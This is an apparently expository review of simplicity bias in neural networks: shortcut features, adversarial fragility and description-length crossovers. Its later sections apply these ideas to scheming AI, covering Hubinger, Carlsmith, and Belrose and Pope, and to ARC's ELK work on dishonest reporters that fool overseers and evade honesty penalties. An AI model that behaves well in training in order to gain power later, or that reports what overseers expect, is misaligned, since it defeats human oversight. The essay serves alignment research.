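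The Occam bound applies to each function separately, but it does not supply the missing proof, because it depends on how many functions have short names and not on whether those functions are simple in any other sense. If we gave 1,000-bit names to random lookup tables, any table that fitted the data would get the same guarantee as an elegant formula with a name of the same length, but almost certainly none of the tables would fit. The bound implies that a fit with a short name is unlikely to be luck, but it does not guarantee that such a fit exists. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* argues that compression bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen code.

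We can check whether a particular network has a short description by compressing it. Qiu and colleagues measured the code length of models that had learned to predict text, so their guarantees don't assume that language is simple. Compression is less convincing as a general explanation of why networks generalise, because most conceivable datasets have no short description, and we still need to know why text, images and arithmetic have short descriptions that suit neural networks.

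The paper considers several explanations for why compact solutions generalise. The world might be simple, but this is too general to explain much. The way people collect and label data might also produce simple patterns. A more specific explanation is that each domain has its own regularities. Batterman and Woodward (2025), for example, attribute the success of networks on photographs to statistical patterns that recur at many scales. If so, we would need a separate explanation for each kind of data, and the best degree of simplicity could vary, as Teney and colleagues' results on images and tabular data suggest.

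## When the simplest solution is the wrong one

The Occam bound covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) opens with a classifier that has to tell white swans from bears. Colour alone gives the right answer for most photographs, and detecting it takes a much simpler mechanism than recognising shapes. A network that learned only colour would do well on similar photographs but misclassify a polar bear as a swan. A preference for compact mechanisms therefore leads to the intended one only if no simpler mechanism fits the training data about as well.

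### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues tested how strong this preference is, using data in which every feature predicts the label perfectly. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to use it. One dataset had 50 features. The first was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separated the classes. Each of the other 49 fell into one of five bands that alternated between the classes, so separating them took four cut-offs.

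To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 banded features left the predictions unchanged and the logits nearly identical. Even with 249 banded features, a wide network used only the simple one. When the simple feature was removed, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the banded features and reached 100% accuracy.

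In an experiment with images, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had to rely on the photographs. Neither an L2 penalty nor dropout changed the general pattern.

This probably happens because the gradient shrinks once the simple feature gives the right answers, so the network learns little else. Shah and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on a simple feature soon far exceed those on a three-band feature, which barely move from their starting values. This holds even if the classes lie much closer together on the simple feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the bias rigorously for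 such networks, because earlier demonstrations had relied on partly synthetic data.

Relying on one feature makes a network easy to fool. If a classifier took a vote among 50 features, an attacker would have to change about 25 of them. Changing each by 1 would move the input a distance of √25 = 5, compared with 1 for a single feature. Shah and colleagues searched for one small change that would ruin the predictions when added to any image, and 99.3% of the change they found was in the digit. On the banded data, essentially the same change fooled networks of different designs. The networks also stayed confident when every complex feature contradicted the simple one, so low confidence could not be used to detect the problem. Training on deliberately altered inputs and combining several networks each helped somewhat, but the resulting models still used none of the complex features.

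Simplicity bias can even lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another experiment, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while the other features, now with seven bands, could still give 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% on test data, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay strengths. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted most of the ambiguous training examples in some way that did not carry over to new ones. Doshi and colleagues' networks also combined a rule with stored exceptions, but no rule could have predicted those exceptions, whereas the seven-band features here could have predicted every label.

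### How much data it takes to displace a shortcut

Description length can be used to calculate when a more accurate rule should win over a simpler one. In the earlier example, a 20-bit shortcut that is right 90% of the time competes with a 500-bit rule that is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits per example, so the corrections outweigh the rule's extra 480 bits after about 1,020 examples. As with the critical dataset size, more data favours the rule because its length is fixed, while the corrections grow with each example. With fewer than about 38 examples, a plain list of yes-or-no labels is shorter than either.

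The crossover depends heavily on how often the shortcut fails in training:

| Shortcut's error rate | Bits per example for corrections | Examples needed before the rule is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1,020 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 5,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 42,000 |
| 0% | 0 | No number is enough |

If a shortcut is never wrong in training, more data of the same kind can't displace it, but a few examples on which it fails can. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. According to a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), moving the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

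Marty and colleagues tested the crossover in image classifiers trained to label handwritten digits as less than or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simpler but unreliable cue. They estimated each feature's description length by shuffling all the other features and adding up a network's extra loss while it learned the remaining one. They used these estimates to predict how many training examples networks would need before switching from colour to shape. When they made the colour less reliable, the networks switched earlier, as in the table.

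They also tested a case in which the intended solution is the simpler one. Each image carried a watermark from a set of patterns specific to its source. Memorising these patterns improved predictions in training but would fail on images from a new source. Networks relied on the digit's shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, and switched to the watermarks when trained on more. The intended solution can therefore be more complex than one shortcut and simpler than another, in which case both too little and too much data are harmful. Across both cases, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although real networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

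The match is impressive, but it partly reflects how Marty and colleagues measure description length. They count a feature as simple if a network learns it from few examples, so the experiment uses one fact about learning to predict another. It does not show that networks prefer programs that are short by an independent measure. The theory also assumes an ideal learner that always finds the shortest description. Shah and colleagues' networks kept using the 95% feature even though they had enough data to learn the perfect ones. Either the data were still below the crossover, or gradient descent failed to find a shorter description.

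### Tasks that need a different bias

Changing the architecture can shift which feature a network uses. Teney and colleagues repeated the test with digits and photographs, this time with ten classes. An ordinary ReLU network did no better than chance on the photographs. A network with an activation function designed to favour the photographs relied on them much more, but after long enough training it came to depend mainly on the digits again.

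In tabular data, a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer. Across 16 such datasets, ordinary networks usually did worse than decision trees, which divide data at sharp thresholds. Teney and colleagues' activation functions closed this gap. The best level of complexity differed between datasets, so no single strength of simplicity bias would have suited them all. Bell and Sagun (*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, 2022) found that the bias can also do harm when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the model than others.

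A stronger simplicity bias can also help on unfamiliar data. When Chang and colleagues varied the bias in CLIP models, those with a stronger bias did better on images from new sources but were less resistant to direct attacks. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that simplicity bias explains poor performance on new kinds of data. Both could be right, because whether simplicity helps depends on which features are simple. Chang and colleagues measure simplicity by sensitivity to coarse detail in an image, and coarse shapes may be more reliable across sources than fine texture.

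### Simplicity and a model's aims

Some AI safety researchers apply the same reasoning to an AI system's goals. They worry about schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. A model that shares its developers' goals could give the same outputs in training. A schemer is therefore like a shortcut with zero training error, and which of the two models emerges depends on the training process's other biases.

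Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that these preferences favour the schemer. In one version of the argument, almost any long-term goal gives a model that understands its situation a reason to behave well in training, whereas few goals match the intended one. A second version compares description lengths, dividing a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for pursuing goals, and a goal. The first two parts should be about equally complex in aligned models and schemers, since both have to understand the world and what their developers want. But an aligned model's goal has to be the intended one, which may be complicated, while a schemer can have whichever long-term goal is simplest.

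Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a probability of about 25% that standard methods would produce schemers if we used them to train goal-directed AIs capable of scheming. However, Carlsmith expects simple goals to save very little, based on two rough estimates:

1. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model.
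2. A schemer needs these concepts too, because it has to work out what its developers reward. It saves only on the part that turns a concept into a goal. Picking out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes 50 bits, or 50 weights at one bit per weight.

Fifty weights is a tiny fraction of a trillion, but whether it matters depends on how the preference for simplicity works. If every extra bit halved a solution's probability, a schemer that was 50 bits simpler would be about 10¹⁵ times as likely. If training instead weighs complexity against fit, a schemer that did worse by 0.001 bits per example would lose that advantage after 50,000 examples. Carlsmith does not assume that each extra bit halves the probability, and Hubinger thinks the size of the gap is unclear. Carlsmith also points out that the extra reasoning a schemer needs may use weights. A very strong preference for simple goals would also predict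 schemers with goals unrelated to their training, such as maximising hydrogen, which Carlsmith doubts.

Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument for scheming because the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those problems are wrong on most of the 100 million possible ones, yet networks do generalise on this task. Goldstein and colleagues showed that training can also reach solutions that generalise badly. They rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples, and got near-perfect training accuracy with test accuracy below 53%, where chance was 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

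In the comments on the essay, defenders of the counting argument reply that we should count weight settings rather than functions. Simple functions correspond to many more weight settings than complex ones, as Valle Pérez and colleagues found in small networks, so the corrected argument predicts that networks generalise. This answers the objection, but to complete the argument we would need to know how many weight settings produce each kind of goal, and neither side has an estimate.

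Belrose and Pope's parallel objection to the simplicity argument is weaker. They say that giving a constant answer everywhere outside the training set would be simpler than generalising, yet networks don't do this. But such a network would still have to store the training answers, which took about 26,000 bits in the modular addition example. Its description therefore grows with the dataset, unlike the description of a schemer's goal.

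Experiments on simplicity bias bear on this dispute only indirectly. Hubinger notes that networks consistently classify shapes by colour when colour and form work equally well. This finding and the results of Shah and colleagues support the premise that training can strongly favour one of two equally good fits. Hubinger also treats grokking as evidence that training ends at the same simple solution whatever route it takes. This argument is less convincing because similar networks can learn different algorithms for modular addition, and Varma and colleagues found that the starting weights affect whether a network ends up with the rule.

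Belrose and Pope argue against scheming by citing spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions first, because a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But a cue that looks subtle in a text may make a large difference to a model's activations, so the change in behaviour need not be sharp relative to the change in activations. None of these results measures how many weights or bits a goal takes, so we cannot conclude from them whether schemers or aligned models are simpler.

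Hubinger accepts that a preference for fast computation would work against schemers, which have to reason on each input about why good behaviour serves their goals. But Hubinger doubts that such a preference is practical. In one set of translation models, the smallest that could fit the training data had the worst test loss. This evidence is limited because it concerns network size, not how much of the network's computation each input needs.

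### Penalties meant to select honest answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined whether penalties could select honest mechanisms. In its main example, an AI system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show in a room that contains a diamond. A second system, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People supply the training answers, so two kinds of reporter fit them equally well. One, the direct translator, converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ if a thief tampers with the camera.

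Weight decay can remove a memorising circuit because storing answers takes more weight with every example. That mechanism doesn't help here, because the translator and the human simulator are both general rules whose size does not depend on the number of examples. The translator becomes more complex as the predictor's model of the world grows, while the human simulator, which models human reasoning, stays the same size. With a sufficiently advanced predictor, a penalty on complexity would therefore favour the human simulator.

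A penalty on computation time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to reason from the video. If simulating a person perfectly took a fixed amount of time, translating from a large enough predictor would still be slower. But perfect reasoning may be too slow for either reporter. Extra time would then always improve accuracy somewhat, and translation might be the better use of it. This would work only if the training questions were hard enough and no other change to the simulator saved more time. ARC could not rule out that some clever dataset meets these conditions.

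ARC also considered three other penalties and found a possible way around each:

- **Using variables that the predictor computes late.** The simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last. But if a thief has already tampered with the camera, it may be clear what a person will believe before it is clear whether the theft will succeed. A dishonest reporter can then answer early.
- **Working with many different predictors.** A translator depends on the details of one predictor. But a dishonest reporter could check for that predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. This check is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of physics might.
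- **Giving inconsistent answers across inputs.** A dishonest reporter could learn to look consistent, perhaps with an effort that does not grow with the predictor. ARC describes its argument for this as far from watertight.

When ARC invited outside solutions in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it said it could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of. According to *ELK prize results*, one group of proposals ran into a counterexample ARC had already listed, in which the reporter uses the predictor's variables as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video. The reporter's answers then depend on the predictor without revealing what the predictor represents.

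These counterexamples show what could go wrong in the worst case, but they don't show how often it would happen. The experiments on shortcuts suggest that general-purpose penalties are unlikely to be enough, since neither L2 regularisation nor dropout made networks use the complex features. Training on examples where the two solutions give different answers works much better, as with the moved coin. Developers could stage thefts that the camera misses and supply the true answers. But a reporter that simulates what the developers know would fit those answers too, and would still fail on thefts that nobody had noticed.
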